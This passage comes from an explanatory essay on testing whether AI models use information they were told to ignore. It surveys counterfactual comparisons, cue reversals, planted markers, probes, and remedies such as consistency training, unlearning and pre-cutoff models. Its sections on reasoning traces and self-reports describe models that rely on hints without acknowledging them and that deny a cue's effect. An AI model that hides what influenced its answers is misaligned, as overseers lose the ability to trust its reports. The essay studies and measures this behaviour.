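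To explain unexpected behavior, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the comparison of responses to prompts containing different information, collecting 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

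Any edit can have side effects, though. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. So a fair comparison should also include edits of similar size that leave the barred information in place.

For knowledge in the weights, developers can create an ignorant system for comparison only if they plan to do so before the model learns the facts. *LeakScale* (2026) uses coding tasks that each depend on a private fact, which a model can't work out from the task. Two copies of a model learn the facts for different tasks, so each copy serves as the ignorant system for the other's tasks. The model chooses one of four values, and a program inserts that value into the code and checks whether the code works. This measures the effect of having learned the facts. Adding an instruction not to use them would make it a test of compliance.

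Comparing existing models takes fewer resources but requires correcting for their other differences. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's Brier score was 0.068 better than GPT-5.1's on late-2024 questions whose outcomes only DeepSeek had probably seen, but about 0.02 worse on questions that were new to both. If DeepSeek would also have been 0.02 worse on the late-2024 questions without knowing the outcomes, that knowledge improved its score by about 0.09. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to check that assumption.

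### Reversing the information

Another method is to change the content of the barred information and see whether the output changes. If a model ignores a note in its prompt, its answers should be the same whether the note favors option A or option B. This test doesn't require a system that lacks the information for comparison, and the two prompts can have the same structure and length.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) used this design with models from five families. The models made choices such as which of two groups of people to save. Each choice had one version without a cue, one with a cue favoring the first group, and one with a matching cue favoring the second. The cues included an appeal to the user's feelings and a supposed survey.

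On average, the cues shifted choices by 12–18 percentage points on three benchmarks. Repeating the version without a cue changed the results by only 1–2.5 points, so chance explains little of the effect. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about whom "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor" changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the group it named. The models were not told to ignore the cues, so these results do not show disobedience.

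The version without a cue is still useful because some models move away from the cue. On two of the benchmarks, 10.5% and 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue. A researcher who looked only for answers that followed the cue would mistake this overcorrection for resistance.

An audit with hundreds of comparisons will also find some effects by chance. On a social bias benchmark, 39.3% of the cases that looked neutral without a cue seemed easier to push in one direction than the other. Correcting for the number of tests reduced that to 28.6%.

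A test that reverses the information to see whether the output changes will miss any effect that doesn't depend on the information's content. For example, Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning almost removed the effect of how low a text's earlier score was, but the text's history of rejection still had an effect. Comparing a low score with a high one would have suggested that the warning had worked.

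A reversal can also change more than one thing. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a model has to explain a fixed answer after seeing an opinion that names either that answer or a different one. Because the answer is fixed, changing which answer the opinion names also changes whether the opinion agrees with it, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

This method is mostly limited to information in the context. A researcher can change an election result given in a prompt, but would have to train the model further to change the result stored in its weights.

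### Planted markers and similar outputs

Mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that don't exist to recognize copies of their maps. The owner of an answer key could similarly change one answer from 421 to 412. A model that solved the problem correctly would write 421, so writing 412 would be good evidence that it had used the key. A random six-digit number would be stronger evidence, since an answer from another source would match it by chance only one time in a million. To test this way whether a model used knowledge in its weights, someone has to plant the marker before training.

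If a planted marker is missing from a model's output, that is only weak evidence that the model did not use the knowledge. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* found that models often ignore planted nonsense that they can see. A false detail that matters to the task is a better marker, but a capable model may notice that it is wrong. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave thirty models multiple-choice questions with hints and found that they followed incorrect hints less often than correct ones. Tests with false markers therefore probably underestimate how often a model would use accurate information.

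Measuring similarity doesn't require planting anything. It can provide good evidence about whether text was copied, as it did against copying in the chardet rewrite, but it is a poor measure of influence. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests*, one part of a model reasons privately and makes a public statement, and another part then checks its work. Even when the second part had no direct access to the private reasoning, a search for shared phrases suggested leakage in 84% of cases. Most of the overlap was legitimate, because both parts were solving the same problem with the same equations and facts.

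Even with phrases from the problem and the public statement excluded, the search still found apparent leakage in 54% of cases when the second part couldn't see the private reasoning, compared with 64% when it could.

A different test worked better, and it needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to words:

1. Record what the second part of the model wrote.
2. Replace the private reasoning with an equally long passage from another problem, and leave everything else unchanged.
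3. Calculate how probable the recorded response is with each passage.

One test is to replace the private passage with another of the same length and see whether the response becomes less probable. If it does, the private passage probably influenced the response. This test found influence in 54.4% of cases with direct access and 13.6% without it. The lengths have to match because a different length would move later words to new positions, which can change their probabilities even if the private passage has no influence.

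The private reasoning still had some influence when the second part couldn't access it directly. The second part could read the public statement, and the model's internal activity at those words carried traces of the private reasoning. Blocking that route eliminated the effect in all 13,734 comparisons of a larger experiment. These results come from versions of a single 7-billion-parameter model, but they show that blocking direct access to a text doesn't necessarily block its influence.

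### Do reasoning traces show what a model used?

Researchers often study this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, it probably relied on the hint, and the researchers check its reasoning trace for an acknowledgment of this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found such acknowledgments in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

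Young repeated the experiment with twelve models whose weights are public. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7–89.9% of the cases in which it changed their answer. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and 79.4% when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to an answer key. The second kind of hint is easier to recognize as improper.

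Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints at a rate of 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, but the choice of model to judge the traces may also explain part of the difference. Redwood Research found that Claude 3 Opus counted far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same DeepSeek-R1 traces. Young's two judging methods gave rates of 68.3% and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. A reported rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what judged the traces and how.

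The final answer usually reveals less than the trace. Using a rougher keyword measure, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so someone reading only its answers would have seen no sign that it had used a hint.

Anthropic had written that such tests no longer worked well because its newer models rarely used the hints. Redwood Research found that all thirty models in its study, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely said so. However, many of the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary may have left out an admission that they used a hint. AI agents ran most of this study, and its author was about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions were accurate.

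The study also found that models disclosed correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because researchers counted a correct hint as effective only if the model had first answered wrongly, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without any hint. After Redwood Research excluded questions that a model ever got right without the hint, the gap fell to 19 points. Information that models are told not to use is usually true, so traces may be least informative in the cases that matter most.

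### Does a model know what influenced it?

A model can also report relying on information it did not use. Zhou and colleagues had models end each answer with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. They checked these reports by rerunning the models without the user's suggestion.

| Model | Named a suggestion that changed its answer | Named a suggestion that didn't |
|---|---|---|
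| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

GPT-5 mini's reports carry little information because it named suggestions almost as often when they had made no difference as when they had. It seems the most open only if the first column of figures is read alone.

Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on reports corrected using reruns without the suggestion. On a test of 1,708 questions, the trained Qwen3-8B named 68% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, up from 6% before training, and 10% of those that hadn't, up from 1%. But training only on users' suggestions made its reports about search results and other tool outputs less accurate. Zhou and colleagues recommend using such reports only alongside reruns, and warn that the same data could teach a model to hide what influenced it.

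Blandfort and colleagues also asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice, and whether it had. In 78% of trials from conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. Some of those denials may have been true, because a cue that shifts the overall rate doesn't change every choice.

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize when a single word influences their output. They deleted a word from the text a model had already written and checked whether the model's most probable next word changed. If it did, they asked the model whether deleting the word would make a difference. Across four models and three sets of questions, the models wrongly said no in 10.7–79.7% of cases. When the researchers instead deleted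 words from the prompt and measured the effect on the entire response, the models denied the effect in 9.1–68.0% of cases.

Many of these influences were probably trivial. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant" became more likely at 12.1%. Such a change needn't affect the final answer, and few people could identify such a small influence on their own choice of words. The results are better evidence that models can't track small influences than that they would fail to notice a leaked answer.

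A model's later explanation may omit even a reason that appears in its own reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted reasons in models' traces for leaving out an obvious answer. One was that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The planted reasons changed what the models wrote, but the models did not report this influence.

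### Looking for use inside the model

Probes can detect some influences that a model doesn't mention. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to recognize when a hint would change a model's answer. They labeled the examples by comparing answers with and without the hint, and kept only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

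Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes had an AUC of 65–82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random case where the hint changes the answer higher than a random case where it doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. After the models had finished reasoning, the probes were better than GPT-5-nano, which read the full traces, at telling whether an answer depended on the hint or merely agreed with it. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger one might have done better.

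An AUC of 82% still allows many errors. Suppose the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for answers that depended on the hint and answers that didn't. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the answers that didn't depend on the hint would then catch only about half of those that did. With an AUC of 65%, it would catch less than a quarter. If 50 of 1,000 answers depended on barred information, the probe with the 82% AUC would correctly flag about 25 of them and wrongly flag 95 others, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

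Finding the information inside a model doesn't show that the model used it, so a probe has to detect whether the model depended on the information. For two of the three models, Mirtaheri and Belkin could identify the hinted option from internal activity at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time, and accuracy was high even when the model had not followed the hint.

Probes may also fail on unfamiliar material. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained 1-billion-parameter models to rely on hints, then compared ways of detecting that reliance. Probes of the model's internal activity at the answer were the most consistently accurate. Reading the reasoning trace worked as well as probing in mathematics, where the reasoning might lead to 50 but the model would give the hinted answer, 60. It worked less well on everyday questions,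 where different lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Detection remained fairly accurate on new mathematics problems but got worse on new everyday questions.

General tools for describing a model's internal activity have been less useful. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behavior. Three such tools made its predictions no more accurate than reading the transcript alone, although other researchers had used them to uncover behavior deliberately trained into models. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

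Researchers still need a system that lacks the knowledge when they train a probe, because they use it to label the training examples. Such a system is easy to get when the knowledge is a hint in a prompt, but much harder when it is a fact in the weights.

### Who should have to prove it?

The evidence is often inconclusive, so the outcome of a dispute may depend on who has to provide it. In *Kastigar*, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on prosecutors because defendants would otherwise have to rely on the prosecutors' good faith. A similar argument applies to companies that run AI systems, because they can keep records, rerun tasks without the barred information and examine a model's weights, while an outsider may have only one answer to examine.

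Whoever benefits from claiming that knowledge was not used should generally have to support the claim. A researcher who presents backtested forecasts as evidence of a model's skill should show that the model's memory of the outcomes doesn't explain the results. A company that promises to ignore a customer's illness should test whether its assistant ignores it, because the customer can't see the answers she would have received if the assistant hadn't known.

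A rule that requires proof of non-use could be unfair to someone who only uses a model. A programmer who gets code from a commercial assistant can't inspect its training data or find an otherwise identical model that never saw a particular library. Copyright law usually requires the library's owner to prove copying. If the programmer had to prove non-use instead, the result would depend on evidence that only the model's developer has. It would be more reasonable to expect the programmer to keep the prompts and files, and the developer to answer questions about training.

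Nobody can prove that the barred information had no influence at all, so the standard of proof has to be one that evidence can meet. A company could specify the information, the task and the most influence it considers acceptable, then publish a test large enough to detect anything above that limit. Without a comparison model that lacks the information, the company can truthfully say that it told its model not to use the information, but not that the model complied.

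## What works better than an instruction?

When an instruction isn't enough, developers can change the model or control what information it receives. Asking a model to recall its cutoff or giving it a decoy word reduces some leaks, but these are still requests that the model may not follow. Stronger remedies, roughly in increasing order of strength, are training the model to comply, removing the knowledge, using a model that never had it, and keeping the information out of the context. Keeping it out of the context can meet the non-use standard exactly, but only if the information isn't also in the weights.

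### Training a model to check dates

The method that Ding and colleagues used to teach models to check facts against a cutoff is called Temporal Critique Fine-Tuning (TCFT). It trains a model to judge answers rather than to write them:

1. The researchers choose a query and a cutoff, such as a request to describe Twitter as of May 1, 2015.
2. They add a candidate answer, which might say that Elon Musk bought the company.
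3. A more capable model, GPT-5.4, writes a critique explaining that the purchase happened in 2022, after the cutoff.
4. GPT-5.4 ends with a verdict on the whole answer, in this case "wrong".
5. The model in training receives the query, the cutoff and the candidate answer, and learns to produce the critique and the verdict.

Afterward, the model answers questions without writing a critique first. Ding and colleagues argue that training on good answers alone isn't enough, because it doesn't teach the model what makes an answer bad. For example, the same statement about Musk is acceptable with a 2023 cutoff but is a leak with a 2020 cutoff.

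They tested TCFT on two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models had to give the dates of events after the cutoff in one task, and write short lists of facts about a topic in the other.

| Model and training | Gave the barred date | Listed claims that leaked | Listed claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no extra training | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
| 7B, imitating good answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
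| 7B, TCFT | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |
| 14B, no extra training | 69.8% | 23.3% | 69.5% |
| 14B, imitating good answers | 20.8% | 16.3% | 71.0% |
| 14B, TCFT | 5.8% | 11.8% | 73.8% |

Leakage fell by an average of 41.89 percentage points across the two tasks for the smaller model and 37.79 for the larger one. Most of the reduction came from the dates, where the smaller model's leakage fell by 76 points, compared with 8 on the lists.

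The result for dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because every cutoff in that test came before the event. The right response was never a date, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything would have scored a perfect 0%. The lists are better evidence, because accuracy rose as leakage fell. When Ding and colleagues used critiques that checked facts but not dates, the smaller model's leakage on lists went back up to 22.0%, so checking dates seems to be what helped. However, the trained 7B model leaked about as much on lists as GPT-5.4 did without the training (13.3%).

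TCFT requires only a few thousand examples for each task and a capable model to write the critiques. Its main limit is that a critique can only address claims stated in the answer. If a model raises a forecast from 40% to 55% because the outcome was in its training data, the answer contains no fact from after the cutoff for a critique to flag. TCFT therefore targets the disclosure of post-cutoff knowledge, and nobody has shown that it reduces the use of that knowledge.

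### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training addresses the use of knowledge more directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) describes the basic procedure. The model first answers a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. The researchers then add a cue, such as a user saying he prefers answer A, and train the model to give its original answer anyway.

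This goal is almost the same as the non-use standard. Suppose the training answers *y* are drawn at random from what the original model, *P*<sub>0</sub>, says to a question *x*. The training adjusts a new model, *P*<sub>θ</sub>, which sees the same question with a cue *k*, to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, k)\big] \;=\; H\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, k)\big)$$

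The first term on the right is the randomness in the original answers, which training can't change. The second measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. A model that reached this minimum would answer the question with the cue exactly as the original model answered it without the cue.

A second version of the method matches the model's internal activity instead of its words. To test whether this could work, Irpan and colleagues copied the activity from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided following the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When the model was trained to produce that activity by itself, the rate was 64%. Anyone who can copy the activity already has the clean prompt and could use that instead, so the training is most useful when nobody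 knows in advance which part of a prompt to delete.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. All four reduced the influence of the cue they trained on, but correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The reductions for correct and wrong cues differed by at most 7 percentage points on the same questions.

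Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a model that can tell when a cue is right. It is closer to a success for someone who wants a model to solve a problem without using a leaked answer, since leaked answers are usually correct. But the models learned to discount the cue whether or not anyone asked them to. An assistant that should ignore a man's illness in a job application still needs to consider it when he asks about medicine. Developers could try training on both kinds of request, using the clean answer as the target only when the prompt says to ignore the information, but neither study tried this.

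The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, the cue always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its influence on wrong answers. Training with cues in several positions helped when the cue came at the end, but in one of the models it halved the effect when the cue came at the beginning.

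One method rewards a model for giving an answer equally often whether or not a cue suggests it. After this training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that contained no cue. A model that favors D will resist suggestions of A, B and C regardless of what it has learned about cues. Its answers with and without the cue may agree, but neither is what the original model would have said, so a test of whether the model uses the cue has to compare both with the original model's answers.

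The models also kept the pathway that had carried the cue. Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads to the values they would have had without the cue, which corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, about as large a share as before training. Consistency training seems to weaken a cue's influence without removing the pathway.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Consistency training needs a clean prompt, which doesn't exist for knowledge stored in the model's weights. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of a text. The simplest form of unlearning adjusts them to lower the probability of text the model should forget, often while continuing ordinary training on text it should keep.

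This works for a fact that nobody should ever get from the model, such as a private address. But Ding and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for a cutoff that changes with every question, because the same model may have to ignore the events of 2022 in one answer and use them in the next.

Knowledge can also return after unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of them, and then tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from those. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Retraining couldn't have taught them the facts they were tested on, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

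Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without retraining. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, and found that on average the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, the share rose to 83%. These methods change the weights so slightly that rounding them to fit in four bits can undo the change.

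Unlearning may still be good enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and wants it to stop stating a fact. It is much less useful to someone who needs to know that the fact doesn't influence the model's output.

### Correcting a large model with two small ones

A method from December 2025 leaves the large model unchanged and corrects its output. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train one small model on what the large model should forget and another on what it should keep. Before each word, all three models score every possible next word, and the method combines the scores:

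$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{keep}} - \ell_{\text{forget}})$$

In terms of probabilities, this is

$$\hat{P} \;\propto\; P_{\text{large}} \cdot \left(\frac{P_{\text{keep}}}{P_{\text{forget}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the small models give a word similar probabilities, the correction barely changes its probability. If the "forget" model gives the word a much higher probability than the "keep" model does, the correction makes it less likely. α sets the strength of the correction.

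Suppose a large model has to predict which of two firms a company will buy. It has memorized the deal and gives the real target 60% and the other firm 40%. The forget model gives the same probabilities, while the keep model gives the real target 30% and the other firm 70%. The real target's probability falls to 30% with α = 1 and to about 11% with α = 2. If an analyst who didn't know about the deal would have given the real target 30%, α = 2 overcorrects.

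Merchant and Levy tried this with Gemma 3 27B and two 4-billion-parameter models. They used 41 corporate takeovers that the large model remembered and a small one mostly didn't, including Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. They asked Gemma which companies each buyer might consider, as if it were the end of the year before the takeover. With the method, Gemma named the real targets significantly less often than without it, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 77.94% to 77.58%. A cruder version, which bans the words the small models disagree on most, lowered the score to 75.09%.

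Running the two small models adds about 30% to the computation for each word, far less than retraining requires. Because the correction happens as the model writes, a researcher can use a different correction for each cutoff, which ordinary unlearning doesn't allow.

The method has two weaknesses as a way to meet the non-use standard. On a general unlearning benchmark, Merchant and Levy chose α by comparing their results with a model retrained without the data. They had no such model for the takeovers, so although Gemma named the real target less often, we can't tell whether it named it as often as an analyst who didn't know the outcome would. Some of the real targets were probably sensible guesses even without that knowledge. The researcher also has to supply the knowledge to be forgotten, which is easy for 41 takeovers but much harder for everything that happened after 2010.

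The correction also depends on the small models predicting the same wording as the large one. If they predict a list in a different format, the difference between their scores may be mostly noise. The correction also requires the model's scores for every word, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide.

### Models that never learned it

The surest way to keep a fact out of a model's weights is to train the model only on text from before the fact existed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained this way on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists similar models from other teams, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

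*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. In April 2026, it was the largest such model its makers knew of. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, and compares it with other models on two multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 25%.

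| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Easy school science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie was only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Part of this shortfall arises because the tests use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the questions about everyday situations in nineteenth-century style, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell to 54.0%, which cut the gap between them from 30 points to 14. The rest is harder to fix, because old text is scarce and often badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on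 conventional machine transcriptions of old texts achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions.

These models also have some knowledge they were meant to lack. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version knows some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text can get into the training data because old books can contain modern introductions and library records can be wrong. TypewriterLM knew about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because its filter dated journals and other series by the year they began, which let later volumes through.

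Still, the leaks are small. Luo and colleagues asked models about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it showed any real knowledge of the event. The version of talkie trained for conversation answered correctly for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. Low leakage means much less when a model knows almost nothing about earlier events either. One model with an 1875 cutoff answered correctly for only 0.5% of events before that date.

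Teaching a model trained only on old text to hold a conversation can introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to rate talkie's answers and to practice conversations with it. After this training, an early version wrote in the style of numbered-list articles, which it hadn't learned from its training text from 1930 and earlier. Luo and colleagues took their example answers from old documents and rejected any containing words that weren't in the source passage, except for a short list of common words.

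Models with recent yearly cutoffs are more useful for backtesting, but Luo and colleagues report that the largest of these have only 4 billion parameters. A fair test of a small model is weak evidence of how well a leading model would forecast.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that depends on this kind of ignorance. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the test would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

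Telling a current model to forget everything since 1911 couldn't replace training a model on data that ends in 1911. The current model was trained on many explanations of general relativity, so if it produced a derivation of the theory, nobody could tell whether it had worked it out or recalled it.

Early attempts show how hard the test is to run. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. He gave it physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Most of its answers failed, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The report also says that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

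A failure by models this small is weak evidence of what a larger one could do. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the people writing the prompts know the answer. Hla also gave his model the thought experiment about a person in an elevator that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. Choosing that clue from everything known at the time is part of the discovery, so the prompt can give the model information that was kept out of its training data.

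### Keeping information out of the context

If the barred information is only in the context, developers can delete it so that the system no longer has it. This takes almost no effort when they know where the information is, and it stopped the leaks from Zhang's game characters. A company that wants a revised text graded as if it were new can leave out the earlier score. It should also leave out the attempt number and the word "revision", because Kapetanovic and colleagues' grader still marked texts down even when it had apparently stopped using the score.

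Deletion is harder when a task needs part of the same material. The man who told an assistant about his illness wants its help with a job application, and the assistant needs his work history, which may be in the same conversation. Developers can then split the job between two agents, much as a clean room splits it between two teams:

1. The first agent can read everything, including the messages about his illness.
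2. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as employers, dates and qualifications.
3. A program checks the form and rejects anything that doesn't belong in those fields.
4. The second agent starts with an empty context, receives only the form and the job advertisement, and writes the application.

With this arrangement, we can check the form instead of the application. Suppose the form is the same, word for word, whether or not the first agent knows about the illness. If the second agent receives nothing else and has no other source for the fact, its applications must follow the same distribution in both cases, which is what the non-use standard requires. This is close to the guarantee Goguen and Meseguer wanted for computers, and checking it requires no statistical test of the second agent's output.

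The form matters because the first agent knows the secret. If it wrote a free summary, it could reveal the illness through what it mentioned, as models did with secret words in their stories. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes can be filled in only 1,024 ways, so it can carry far less information than a page of prose. But a single box is enough to reveal whether someone is ill, so someone who isn't looking at the case has to choose the fields in advance. Even an accurate form may show a two-year gap in employment. The second agent may guess the reason, as any reader of the application could, and the standard permits that.

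The second agent also loses whatever useful information the form leaves out. In the *HEAMS* comparison, the assistant with no memories left out most of the details it was allowed to include.

### When both agents share the same weights

Separating agents controls what each one reads, but two agents on the same model have learned the same things in training. If the first agent removes every mention of an election result from a set of documents, the second may still remember who won. Similarly, if a famous open-source program is rewritten in two sessions, the second may remember the original code.

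Splitting the work between two models can help. For a backtest, a current model could collect documents from before the cutoff, and an older model whose training ended before the event could make the forecast. But the current model's training data covers the event, which may affect which documents it picks. Asked for material on Silicon Valley Bank from January 2023, it might pick articles about uninsured deposits that few people thought were important then. Using a search rule and date limit fixed in advance is safer than letting the model choose.

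### Matching the remedy to the request

The weakest remedy that will do depends on whether the request concerns disclosure or use, and on where the information is.

| Request | Weakest remedy likely to meet it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a company as of 2015 without later facts | An explicit instruction before the question, and a check of each claim's date | Later knowledge affects the emphasis |
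| Keep a fact out of a message to someone else | An instruction, and a check of the message before it goes out | The message hints at the fact |
| Grade a revised text as if it were new | Deleting the score and all other signs of the earlier attempt | The text itself mentions the revision |
| Solve a test without its answer key | Removing the key and blocking other copies | The model remembers the answers from training |
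| Write a job application unaffected by an illness | A new chat, or a separate agent, that never receives the fact | Permitted details suggest it |
| Keep a fact out of a model whose weights are public | Retraining without the data | Other training text implies the fact |
| Measure forecasting skill on past events | A model whose training ended before the events | Misdated text, or documents chosen with hindsight |
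| Write a program that doesn't copy another | An instruction, and a comparison of the finished code and design | A protected part survives in a changed form |
| Rewrite a program in a genuine clean room | A model that never saw the code, working from a checked specification | The specification contains protected material |
| Test whether AI could have discovered general relativity | A model trained only on text from before the theory | The prompts contain clues chosen by people who know it |
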